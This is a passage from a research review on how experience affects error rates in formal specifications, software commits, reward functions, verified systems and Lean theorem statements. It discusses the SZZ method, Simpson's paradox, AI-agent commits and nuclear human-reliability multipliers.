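Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve validation by making people work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid in a similar game, in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to its opponents. One group only gave answers. Two other groups first had to draw either three winning paths for the agent to support the answer "valid" or one losing path to support "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked that each path satisfied the specification.

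| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the three groups did not differ significantly. Accuracy was higher than in the first experiment, but this is weak evidence of greater ability, because it is easier to guess correctly with two options. If people knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, they would have known about 30% of the answers in this experiment and 18% in the earlier one.

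The bias towards "valid" did not clearly reappear, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Drawing a losing path may have encouraged some participants to look for failures. One participant described imagining that the robot wanted to be caught, which is a good way to search for harmful behaviour that the specification permits.

About a third of the paths that people drew without feedback did not satisfy the specification. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it than people who gave the right answer. Those who answered wrongly had understood the rules well enough to follow them, but had not found the exception. Some of those who answered correctly did so for a wrong reason, using a path that the specification did not allow.

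### Few experts on an unfamiliar task

Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity with formal methods. This is only weak evidence that familiarity doesn't help, because just seven participants rated theirs above 3 out of 5. Even if familiarity had been spread more evenly, an experiment of this size would miss a correlation of 0.28 about half the time. The two results are therefore consistent with each other and with a small benefit from familiarity. A large benefit fits these results less well, but neither experiment included enough experts to estimate their accuracy reliably.

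The task was also new to everyone. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists in formal methods often use specifications to design systems or prove things about them, and do not necessarily practise checking them by hand. At work they would know the system, could spend more than a minute or two on each specification, and might use a program to search for losing plans. Such a program needs an exact definition of a loss, which these games had. But Hurley and colleagues used winning to represent intentions that are hard to write down, such as completing a task safely, and for those a person still has to recognise which behaviours are unacceptable.

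Both groups suspect that a different kind of practice would help more. Siu and colleagues suggest training in auditing or quality assurance, which teaches people to look for ways rules can fail. Hurley and colleagues propose testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, and also think people who know the task domain would be more suitable participants. A robot's operator might think of a dangerous situation that a logician would overlook, just as the accountants recognised accounting errors that others missed. But the operator would also need to work out whether the formula permits that situation, and neither experiment tested anyone with both kinds of knowledge.

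## Records of real software projects

Records of software projects, unlike the experiments, cover hundreds of thousands of changes that programmers made in their ordinary work. Programmers store each change as a commit in a version control system such as Git. A commit has a date, a message and a named author. The author's earlier commits show how long that person has worked on the project and which files that person has changed.

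In several large projects, people who had contributed for longer made fewer faulty commits. Knowing the file being changed seems to matter more than general experience. However, the studies conflict, perhaps partly because experienced people get harder work.

### Tracing a bug to its author

Programmers don't label commits as faulty when they make them, so researchers find faulty commits by working backwards from later fixes. This method is called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?* (Eyolfson, Tan and Lam, 2011) illustrates it with two invented programmers, Alice and Bob. Alice changes `if (i <= 128)` to `if (i < 128)` in a commit with the message "I fixed a bug!". Git's "blame" command shows that Bob made the commit that last changed the old line, so the researchers count his commit as faulty and work out how much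 experience he had when he made it.

The first difficulty is finding the bug fixes. Only 2.3% of those in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, were linked to a bug report, so Eyolfson and colleagues searched the commit messages for the word "fix". When they checked 200 Linux commits by hand, 87% of those the search had picked out were real fixes, but it had missed 27% of the real fixes. A "fix" can also adapt correct code to a new requirement, in which case the original author made no error.

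Bugs can also be attributed to the wrong person. *KG-Commit* (2026) gives the example of a commit that moves a file while another file still refers to the old location, so the program no longer builds. The natural fix is to update the reference, but SZZ would then attribute the bug to whoever wrote the old reference, which was correct at the time. Omissions are also hard to attribute, because a missing line has no author. When a fix only adds a line, Eyolfson and colleagues attribute the bug to whoever wrote the line before it. If omissions are as common in programs as they were in the wall task, that rule determines who is blamed for many bugs.

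Later versions of the method correct some of these errors. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes versions that ignore changes to comments and formatting, or that exclude refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If the remaining errors affect everyone equally, they make experienced and inexperienced people look more alike than they are.

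*Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, a follow-up study by Eyolfson and colleagues, added the Xorg server, which handles graphical displays. They found a spike in faulty commits among people with about eight years on the project. Keith Packard, a major contributor, had made large improvements at that point, and other commits later modified them. The search for bug fixes had wrongly included some of these later commits because their messages mentioned "fixed-point" arithmetic or a file called `xfixes.c`. Correcting 12 misclassified commits lowered the share of the spike's 33 commits counted as faulty from 61% to 24%.

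### Time on the project

The 2011 study covers 222,332 commits to Linux and 31,098 to PostgreSQL, a database system. About a quarter of the commits in each project later needed a fix. In Linux, the share was about 30% for authors with less than two years on the project and 21% for those with more, an error ratio of 1.4. Linux authors did better than average only after about 960 days. The equivalent figure for PostgreSQL was about 3,000 days, but its records list the person who accepted each change, who usually did not write it.

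The dates of the Linux record distort the comparison. The record begins in April 2005, so anyone who had worked on Linux since the 1990s counts as a newcomer until 2007, which probably makes the newcomers look better than they were. But the record ends in November 2010, and the bugs in it took 1.4 years to fix on average. All the commits by people with over two years on the project date from after April 2007, so their bugs had less time to be found, which makes the senior authors look better. People who stay for two years may also have been more capable from the start.

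The gap of nine percentage points is not much larger than the gap between commits made at different times of day. In the follow-up study, 29% of Linux commits made between midnight and 4 a.m. were faulty, compared with 23% of those made between 8 a.m. and noon.

The follow-up also found no clear relation between the number of lines people had written and their share of faulty commits in Linux or Xorg, although PostgreSQL authors who had written more did better. Experience on a related project did not seem to help either. People who worked on both Linux and Xorg had a faulty share of 25.1% in Linux, against 25.6% for those who worked only on Linux. In Xorg they did worse than the others, at 21.2% against 17.2%. Eyolfson and colleagues suggest that these people may have written more low-level code, such as drivers, which tends to contain more bugs.

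Results from other projects are also mixed. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) traced 12,006 bug-introducing changes in 14 Java projects and found that developers with more experience were less likely to introduce bugs. *An Empirical Study on Method-Level Performance Evolution in Open-Source Java Projects* (2025) examined whether 1,499 changes made programs slower or faster. The effect of experience was statistically significant but very small (0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1).

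### Knowing the particular file

Time spent on a project combines general experience in the project with experience of particular files. Rahman and Devanbu (2011), in *Ownership, Experience and Defects*, measured the two separately, tracing bug fixes in four open-source projects to the developers who had written the repaired code. Aranda (2011), in *Ownership, Experience, and Defects*, summarises the results as showing that people who knew the file were less likely to introduce defects into it, whereas general experience was not correlated with the defect rate. In Eyolfson and colleagues' account of the results, however, general experience had no clear relation to defects in two of the projects, Apache and Evolution, and was associated with more defects in the other two, Gimp and Nautilus.

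Tufano, Bavota and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits*, compared 3,439 commits that later needed a fix with about 22,000 that did not, all from five Java projects. The developers who made the faulty commits had more experience with the files they changed, the opposite of what the researchers expected. These developers also made more complex changes, which could explain the result.

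The way Tufano and colleagues measured experience may also explain some of it. One measure was the share of a person's past commits that involved the same files. Someone whose only two earlier commits were to a file scores 100%, while someone who made 100 of their 1,000 commits to it scores 10%. The measure captures how concentrated a person's work has been rather than how well they know the file. Another measure, which compared the words in a file with those in all the files the person had changed, has a similar weakness.

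A developer's knowledge of a file can also go out of date. Tufano and colleagues compared faulty commits with other commits and found that, before the faulty ones, other people had made more changes to the files since the developer last worked on them. The developer may remember how a file used to work and miss what has changed.

### Code with many occasional contributors

Researchers can also study familiarity by counting how many people work on each part of a program. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues did this for Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011). They counted someone as a minor contributor to a binary (one of the compiled files that make up Windows) if they had made less than 5% of the changes to it. Wilson's 2011 review with the same title reproduces the correlations between such measures and the number of failures.

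| Measure of a binary | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Number of all contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Main contributor's share of changes | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |

The correlations for Windows 7 after release are low partly because few failures had been reported when Bird and colleagues did the analysis. Binaries with more minor contributors had more failures even after the researchers controlled for known influences on quality such as size and complexity.

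These numbers are far higher than the correlations between experience and performance in the programming experiments, but they describe pieces of software, not people, so they do not show that the minor contributors wrote the bugs. The count of minor contributors predicts failures only slightly better than the count of all contributors, so it may partly reflect how much development work a binary received. Problems in a component may also bring in contributors from other teams who need something in it changed.

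Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, by Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, examined seven open-source Java projects, and its results raised doubts about whether ownership affects quality in general. *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, by Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), objects that Foucault and colleagues kept the 5% threshold for single files, which have far fewer contributors than a Windows binary. With a threshold of 50%, Greiler and colleagues confirmed the relationship in four Microsoft products. Typically, 74% of the files that their ownership measures flagged contained a bug, but the measures flagged only 38% of the files with bugs.

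### When senior people get the hardest changes

Managers usually give difficult work to people they trust, and this can make the most reliable people look the least reliable. Suppose seniors make errors half as often as juniors on both easy and hard changes, and each group makes 100 changes. If most of the hard changes go to the seniors, they can still make more errors in total.

| Type of change | Faulty changes by juniors | Faulty changes by seniors |
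|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Hard | 5 of 10 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All | 14 of 100 (14%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

The seniors' overall error rate is one and a half times the juniors', although a senior is less likely to make an error on any given change. If each group had made 50 easy and 50 hard changes, the rates would have been 30% for juniors and 15% for seniors. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

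In Linux, people who committed daily had the lowest share of faulty commits, and people who had made only one commit had the second lowest. Eyolfson and colleagues presume that the single commits were simple or that others reviewed them closely. In Xorg, 16.6% of commits by people who did not commit daily were faulty, below the project's average of 20.3%.

Difficulty also seems to have a larger effect than experience in the study of program speed. The most complex changes slowed programs down in 23.6% of cases and the simplest in 15.5%, but even this association was weak. Serious security flaws also often come from difficult work. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) analysed over 30,000 commits that introduced or fixed vulnerabilities. The commits that introduced vulnerabilities were much larger than those that fixed them. Many of the 23 large commits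 checked manually were complex and well reviewed, not careless. These findings do not measure developers' experience, but they suggest that counting security flaws per developer would penalise people who take on large features. Some of the large commits also combined several earlier ones, which hides when the flaw first appeared.

Researchers can correct for difficulty by comparing only changes of similar size and complexity. Size is easy to measure, but a two-line change to code that coordinates several processors can be harder than a new 500-line report. Code review can also skew the comparison. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) suggests that less experienced developers may get more experienced reviewers. If so, their finished commits reflect the reviewers' skill as well as their own, and the records understate the benefit of experience.

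A single company can rarely tell from its own records whether experienced developers make fewer errors. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) followed 19 developers for six months and reported that each person's defect count was too small to give a stable estimate. One developer had 10 defects in 24 tasks over three months, or 0.42 per task. If defects occur at random, that record is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.20 to 0.77 per task, so a developer whose recorded rate is half a colleague's may just have been lucky.

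### An expert brought in from outside

None of these studies directly compares familiarity with the code against total years as a programmer. Rahman and Devanbu measured general experience within the same project, and the Linux study measured it as time since the first commit there, so someone with 20 years at other companies would count as a beginner in both. The evidence on career years comes mainly from experiments and developers' exercise records, which show little benefit beyond the first few years. That evidence and Rahman and Devanbu's results suggest that familiarity with the code is the better predictor, but Tufano and colleagues found a conflicting result, so its advantage is not well established.

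An outside expert may know the programming language better than anyone on the team but not know why a certain check exists or which other files depend on it. The expert also begins as a minor contributor to every component. Bird and colleagues recommend that minor contributors discuss their planned changes with developers who know the component, and that reviewers check those changes especially closely. This advice applies to specialists as much as to new graduates. A company choosing between the two for the same change should probably still prefer the specialist, since the records give no evidence that general skill is useless, but it should not expect the specialist's error rate elsewhere to carry over from the first day.

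Experts are often hired for a project's hardest problem, so a high fault rate in an expert's first months would be weak evidence that hiring them was a mistake.

### When an AI agent writes the code

All these studies assume that the author named in a commit wrote the code and learned about the file by doing so. AI coding agents, which carry out programming tasks from a written request, weaken both assumptions. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 code repositories had adopted such agents by February 2026.

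Some agents commit under their own names, but others leave no signature. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to detect the commits of this second group. When such a commit carries a developer's name, SZZ attributes the agent's errors to the developer. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a developer who approves a change without noticing that the model has written a division by zero. The developer may be responsible for the failure, but the error is weak evidence of how often that person makes errors when writing code.

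Commit counts have also become a less reliable measure of how well a developer knows a file, because someone using a coding agent can make 100 commits to it in a month without reading most of it. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), four well-known practitioners all hold the human responsible for the result, but one developer quoted there no longer reads most of the code.

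When agents sign their work, researchers can compare it with people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed changes that popular open-source projects accepted in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the 2,012 changes by agents needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of the 4,063 changes by people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The tasks given to agents may have differed from those people kept. Agents have also improved considerably since then, so the gap may no longer exist.

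The 2.34% rate for human changes is about a tenth of the rates in the Linux and PostgreSQL records, mainly because of how Takerngsaksiri and colleagues defined a fault. They counted a change as faulty only if a fix appeared within 30 days and human annotators and a language model judged that the fix repaired that specific change. Before this check, 14.7% of the human changes had a possible fix, about six times the final rate.

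Comparing commits by how much an agent contributed may be more useful than comparing individual developers. *SWE-chat* (2026) used an automatic scanner to count new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.12 for commits that people wrote alone, 0.15 for those that people and agents wrote together, and 0.47 for "vibe-coded" commits, which people left almost entirely to an agent. A developer's record could therefore change with how much they delegate, even if their skill stayed the same.

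Reviewing code might replace writing it as evidence that someone knows it. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* already added review activity to measures of ownership for six releases of two large systems, Qt and OpenStack. But *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) points out that a recorded approval does not show whether anyone verified the change. To find out whether familiarity still prevents errors, researchers may have to test reviewers' knowledge of a file before they approve a change to it.

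## Flaws in specifications written by specialists

Project records can show that a change was faulty, but they rarely show whether the programmer or the requirement was at fault. Case studies that examine the specifications themselves show specialists making basic errors in their own fields, but they are much less useful for measuring how much expertise helps. Researchers often pick a case because something in it failed, few studies count the opportunities for error, and almost none includes novices doing the same task.

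### A reward function that teaches an agent to starve

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. The reward function, the formula that awards the points, is a specification because it defines what counts as good behaviour. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the highest total over a whole run.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people at four US research universities to write reward functions for a small game. All of them had used or researched reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were PhD students. The game's agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be not hungry for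 as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the points per step for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

A simple reward function, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, describes the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. However, 97% of the participants added hints about how to succeed, such as points for not being thirsty. Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%, 95% confidence interval roughly 36% to 70%) submitted a reward function that failed to describe the task. Most of the failures appeared only in harder layouts. Twenty-five reward functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

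One participant chose these values:

| State of the agent | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The ranking of the four states looks reasonable, but the agent's best strategy under these rewards is to drink for ever and never eat. An agent that keeps drinking at the water earns about 0.3 points per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on this grid. The walk there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points. The agent can then eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns 10 points, but it loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. The trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and that assumes the agent does not become thirsty on the way to the food.

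Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One who did mention it warned that the agent might collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. That participant's own reward function still gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. These errors are mistakes rather than slips, because the participants typed the values they intended.

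Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants fitted their reward functions too closely to one algorithm. Each of the 15 had tried and rejected a reward function that did much better than their final choice when tested with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence of error, because participants chose their reward functions to work with their own algorithm and settings, which the researchers replaced for this test.

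The 53% is a true error rate, since each person had one opportunity to err, but the participants were mostly students working for an hour. Professionals with more time might do better. However, in a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, so at least the method is common among experienced people.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

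Researchers who publish reward functions have had months to get them right. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, rather than picking papers for their flaws.

They applied eight checks. One was for rewards or penalties based on how a car drives instead of on the results, and 13 of the 19 papers clearly had them. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Other checks were for missing outcomes, such as passengers' comfort, or for two terms that measure the same thing.

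Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, two outcomes that people could easily rank. Knox and colleagues could estimate scores for both in nine papers, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. One of the seven concerned a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody.

The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator also used in several of the other papers, shows how this happens. It gives the following points for a crash at 60 km/h halfway along a one-kilometre route.

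| Part of the reward | Parked | Crash halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, 1 point per metre | 0 | 500 |
| Speed gained, 0.05 points per km/h | 0 | 3 |
| Collision damage, if total | 0 | −0.00002 |
| Leaving the lane completely | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 501 |

The deduction for the collision would have to be about 25 million times larger before the parked car scored higher. Even then, a car could take far too much risk and still outscore a parked one. Completing the route earns 1,003 points, so if a car crashed once in every 2,000 trips, the deduction would have to be about two million points for the parked car to score higher on average.

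Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash roughly once every 2,000 km. All nine reward functions would reward driving more than staying parked even for a car that crashed more often than that. For the two that ranked the parked car above the crash, this would still be true of a car that crashed about once per kilometre in one case and once every 110 metres in the other.

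The researchers who wrote these formulas presumably knew that crashes are bad. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. A large crash penalty can also teach an unskilled system never to move, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty small at first. Knox and colleagues suggest raising it as the driving improves. Many of the papers also evaluated the trained cars by measures other than the reward. The formulas were therefore partly training aids, and their flaws would matter most if someone trained a more capable system on them and trusted the result.

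*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these eight manual checks. It describes at least one of them, testing whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, as impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving.

### Bugs in software with finished proofs

Developers who prove software correct are specialists in exact specification. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers work together, for instance by keeping copies of the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs in a search that took more than eight months.

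| Location of the bug | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No requirement to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Server assumes that a client's request always arrives in one piece |
| Verification tools | 3 | Build tool reports success after the proving program has crashed |

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate, although protocols are notoriously hard to program. A year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems were larger and had far more users to notice problems, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the proofs removed the kind of error they covered.

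The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it did not require the program to discard duplicate requests, which can occur on any network. If the program adds one to a counter twice for the same request, the total is wrong. The program did discard duplicates, but after Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, it still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their understanding of "linearizability", the standard property they had set out to prove, did not include handling duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally rely on protection against duplicates. The two groups of specialists disagreed about what the term covers, and someone building on the system could easily have assumed that it handled duplicates.

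The other specification bug looks more like a slip. In a test program for Chapar, one user uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". Anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. When the post said "Uploaded", the program should have checked that the photo was not empty, but it checked the post instead, which could not be empty because it contained that word.

Most of the remaining bugs came from wrong assumptions about ordinary parts of a computer system. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between could destroy data. Fonseca and colleagues' definition of a specification includes assumptions about the environment. By that definition, as many as 13 of the 16 bugs involved a specification, compared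 with two under the narrower count.

They also built a tool that looks for missing requirements by disabling parts of a program and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification probably places no requirements on the disabled part. This can reveal that a specification is too permissive, which people reading temporal logic often miss. However, the tool can find a missing requirement only if a programmer has already built the behaviour, so it cannot reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

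### Accidents and unsafe requirements

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes the much broader claim that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors", which Hurley and colleagues quote in their study of signal temporal logic. In such an accident, the software meets its specification, but the specification is wrong for the situation.

Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft supports part of this claim. The safety-related errors arose most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. The second cause resembles the wrong assumptions in the verified systems. But testing caught these errors, so they can't show what share of accidents comes from requirements.

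Even if Leveson is right about accidents, teams need not make more errors in requirements than in code. Suppose a team makes 100 coding errors and 10 errors in the requirements. Tests based on the requirements might expose 99 of the coding errors but only two of the requirements errors, since code that follows a wrong requirement will pass a test based on it. Eight of the nine remaining errors (89%) would then be in the requirements.

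Accident reports are also weak evidence of whether expertise reduces errors. Experienced engineers probably write most of the requirements for aircraft and reactors, so they would be responsible for most of the unsafe ones even if they made errors far less often than beginners.

### Mathematical statements that experts had already reviewed

Audits of formal mathematics come closer to measuring an error rate. Mathematicians increasingly write theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. As with software, a valid proof does not show that the formal statement means what its author intended.

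Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote formal statements of the main results of 50 recent papers by hand over ten months. The team had expertise in several fields of mathematics and experience with Lean. After an in-depth human review, they used AI models to audit every statement and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 (22%, 95% confidence interval roughly 13% to 35%).

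This is the rate after specialists had checked the work. The team had begun with the statements that were easiest to formalise, and rated 36 of the 50 at the lowest of five levels of difficulty, so the rate for harder theorems might well be higher. But a single statement can rely on several definitions, so the rate per line or per definition would be lower.

In another seven cases, the audit found that the theorem was false as printed because the published paper omitted an assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial. One theorem, for example, sets an upper limit on a positive quantity using the logarithm of a whole number. The paper needed to state that the number was at least 2, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and a positive quantity cannot be 0 or less. Browning and colleagues note that authors sometimes rely on unstated conventions, although these may be clear to other experts in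 the field. Domain expertise can therefore contribute to this kind of error, because experts may leave out conditions that seem obvious to them.

Larger collections give counts of errors but not reliable rates. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements, many of them unsolved problems. People with both Lean expertise and knowledge of the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but the project has still corrected 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning. For the same project, Browning and colleagues report 511 corrections and 3,604 statements in October 2026. The corrections amount to about 4% of the statements by the first set of figures and about 14% by the second. Neither percentage includes errors that nobody has found, and contributors wrote most of the recent entries with AI tools.

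An older collection, miniF2F, contains 488 competition problems. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found differences between the ordinary-language and formal versions of more than half of them. Many of these differences made a problem easier, for instance by giving the answer a contestant would have to find. Some may have been deliberate. Only 16 problems (3%) were impossible to prove as written.

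Some errors are hard to spot without knowing the notation well. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement that *n* − 1 + 1 = *n* is therefore false when *n* is 0, because the left side equals 1. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks for such traps on five collections and their later versions. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked proof that something was wrong. Half of the 398 involved one collection's practice of adding unproved assumptions that a solver could simply cite. The totals also count duplicate problems more than once and include many statements that AI systems translated, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate for experts.

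Human judgements about whether two formal statements match also need checking. *SemantEq* (2026) re-examined the pairs that people had labelled as matching in a test set of 1,303 pairs, and changed 102 of the labels. Because it covered only accepted pairs, it could not show whether people had also rejected good ones. The original reviewers had compared each formal statement with the problem in ordinary language, whereas the new review compared it with another formal version, so some of the 102 changes may reflect the different standard and not a reviewer's error.

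## Why experience removes some errors and leaves others

In the studies so far, experienced people made far fewer errors of some kinds than less experienced people did, but almost as many of other kinds. Experienced Alloy users hardly ever made syntax errors, but researchers who knew temporal logic still left out "always". A good explanation should account for both results and predict which of the remaining errors more practice would remove.

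### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In the 1990 book *Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason classified errors by where an action goes wrong. Suppose someone is writing rules for a lift in temporal logic. A writer who means to type `lamp` but types `call` makes a slip. A writer who plans to add a rule about the doors but forgets after a phone call has a lapse. A writer who wrongly believes that "until" does not require the lift to arrive makes a mistake, because the formula is what the writer intended.

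Reason also distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make the first when they apply a familiar rule where it does not fit, and the second when they reason about a new problem with too little knowledge. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who compared cosines instead of angles made the first kind, because they applied a familiar rule that did not fit a computer's rounded numbers.

Practice should help most with errors caused by missing knowledge, since someone who has learned what "until" means no longer has to guess. Its effect on slips is less certain. A practised typist hits fewer wrong keys, but people also pay less attention to actions that have become automatic. Some slips happen only after practice, such as using a shortcut from an old program in a new one. Fluency can also make readers miss errors. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, ask participants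 in a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to read the phrase "Paris in the the spring". Fluent readers often miss the second "the", which a child spelling out each word would probably notice.

Knowledge alone can prevent only some types of spreadsheet error. Panko reports an experiment in which 45% of the errors were logic errors, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical, such as typing errors. If practice removed every logic error and nothing else, people would make 45% fewer errors, an error ratio of only about 1.8. These categories do not match Reason's exactly, though. Panko classes the omissions in the wall task as lapses, because the instructions overloaded people's memory, but someone can also leave out a cost because they never knew it belonged there.

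### Errors in office work

In *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work* (1992), Prümper, Zapf and colleagues observed 174 clerical workers at 12 companies during their normal work. They measured expertise by how long each person had worked with a computer, how many programs they knew and how much of the day they spent at the computer.

Experts made fewer knowledge errors than novices but no fewer errors of other kinds. They also spent less time dealing with their errors. This is roughly what we would expect from Reason's categories. Quick recovery is a real benefit that error counts don't measure, although it helps only with errors that people notice.

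The comparison has the usual weaknesses of field research. The experts may have had harder work, and if they got more done in the same time, an equal number of errors would mean a lower error rate per action. The three measures of expertise also gave different results. Someone who uses one program all day gets plenty of practice with it but may know little about any other, so these workers did not fall on a single scale from novice to expert.

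### The multipliers for nuclear plant workers

The claim that experience at most halves the error rate comes largely from a handbook for estimating human error in nuclear power plants. An analyst using the handbook starts with a basic error rate for a task and multiplies it by a number that depends on the worker's experience, the level of stress and the type of task. Tasks are either step-by-step, meaning the worker follows a procedure, or dynamic, meaning the worker must make decisions and keep track of several things at once. Panko reproduces the multipliers from the handbook's 1983 edition.

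| Stress | Type of task | Experienced | Novice | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Step-by-step | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | Dynamic | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Optimum | Step-by-step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimum | Dynamic | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderately high | Step-by-step | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Moderately high | Dynamic | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Swain and Guttmann explain the basis for these numbers in the 1980 draft edition of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They had hardly any recorded error rates from nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from other industries, military work and laboratory experiments, often relying on two or three people who knew the task well. They based the multipliers for novices on their own judgement. They suspected that a multiplier of 2 was too low for maintenance workers, whose training was less complete, but used it as an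 interim figure.

Swain and Guttmann defined novices unusually, as people who had spent less than six months in the job after qualifying for it. They call this limit arbitrary, although it matched common practice in industry and the opinions of senior operators. A control room operator already needed three years of experience in nuclear plants to get a licence. The extra six months were meant to give the operator confidence in making decisions and a feel for the particular plant.

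### Do the multipliers apply to spreadsheets?

Panko uses the table to argue that experience has a limited effect on spreadsheet errors, that error rates hardly fall after six months, and that the ratio reaches 2 only as stress increases and never goes higher. However, the table already has a ratio of 2 for dynamic tasks under optimum stress. It also has only two categories of experience, so the claim that people stop improving after six months is an assumption of the method and not a finding.

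The novices in the table are more like a qualified accountant in a new job than a student opening a spreadsheet for the first time. A comparison that starts after three years of experience should give a smaller ratio than one that starts with beginners. The handbook also gives no estimate for errors of judgement by operators who have read their instruments correctly. Many logic errors in spreadsheets are of this kind, such as choosing the wrong way to calculate a tax.

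Each ratio in the table compares people under the same stress, but experience can change how stressful a situation feels. Swain and Guttmann note that joining a busy motorway worries a new driver but hardly bothers an experienced one. If an unexpected event puts a novice under moderately high stress but leaves an experienced worker at the optimum, their error multipliers for a dynamic task are 10 and 1. Experience can also make work dull. Swain and Guttmann apply the multiplier for very low stress to people who are badly overqualified for their jobs, so on a step-by-step task such a person would err twice as often as a novice who found it interesting. The novice-to-experienced error ratio can therefore range from 0.5 to 10.

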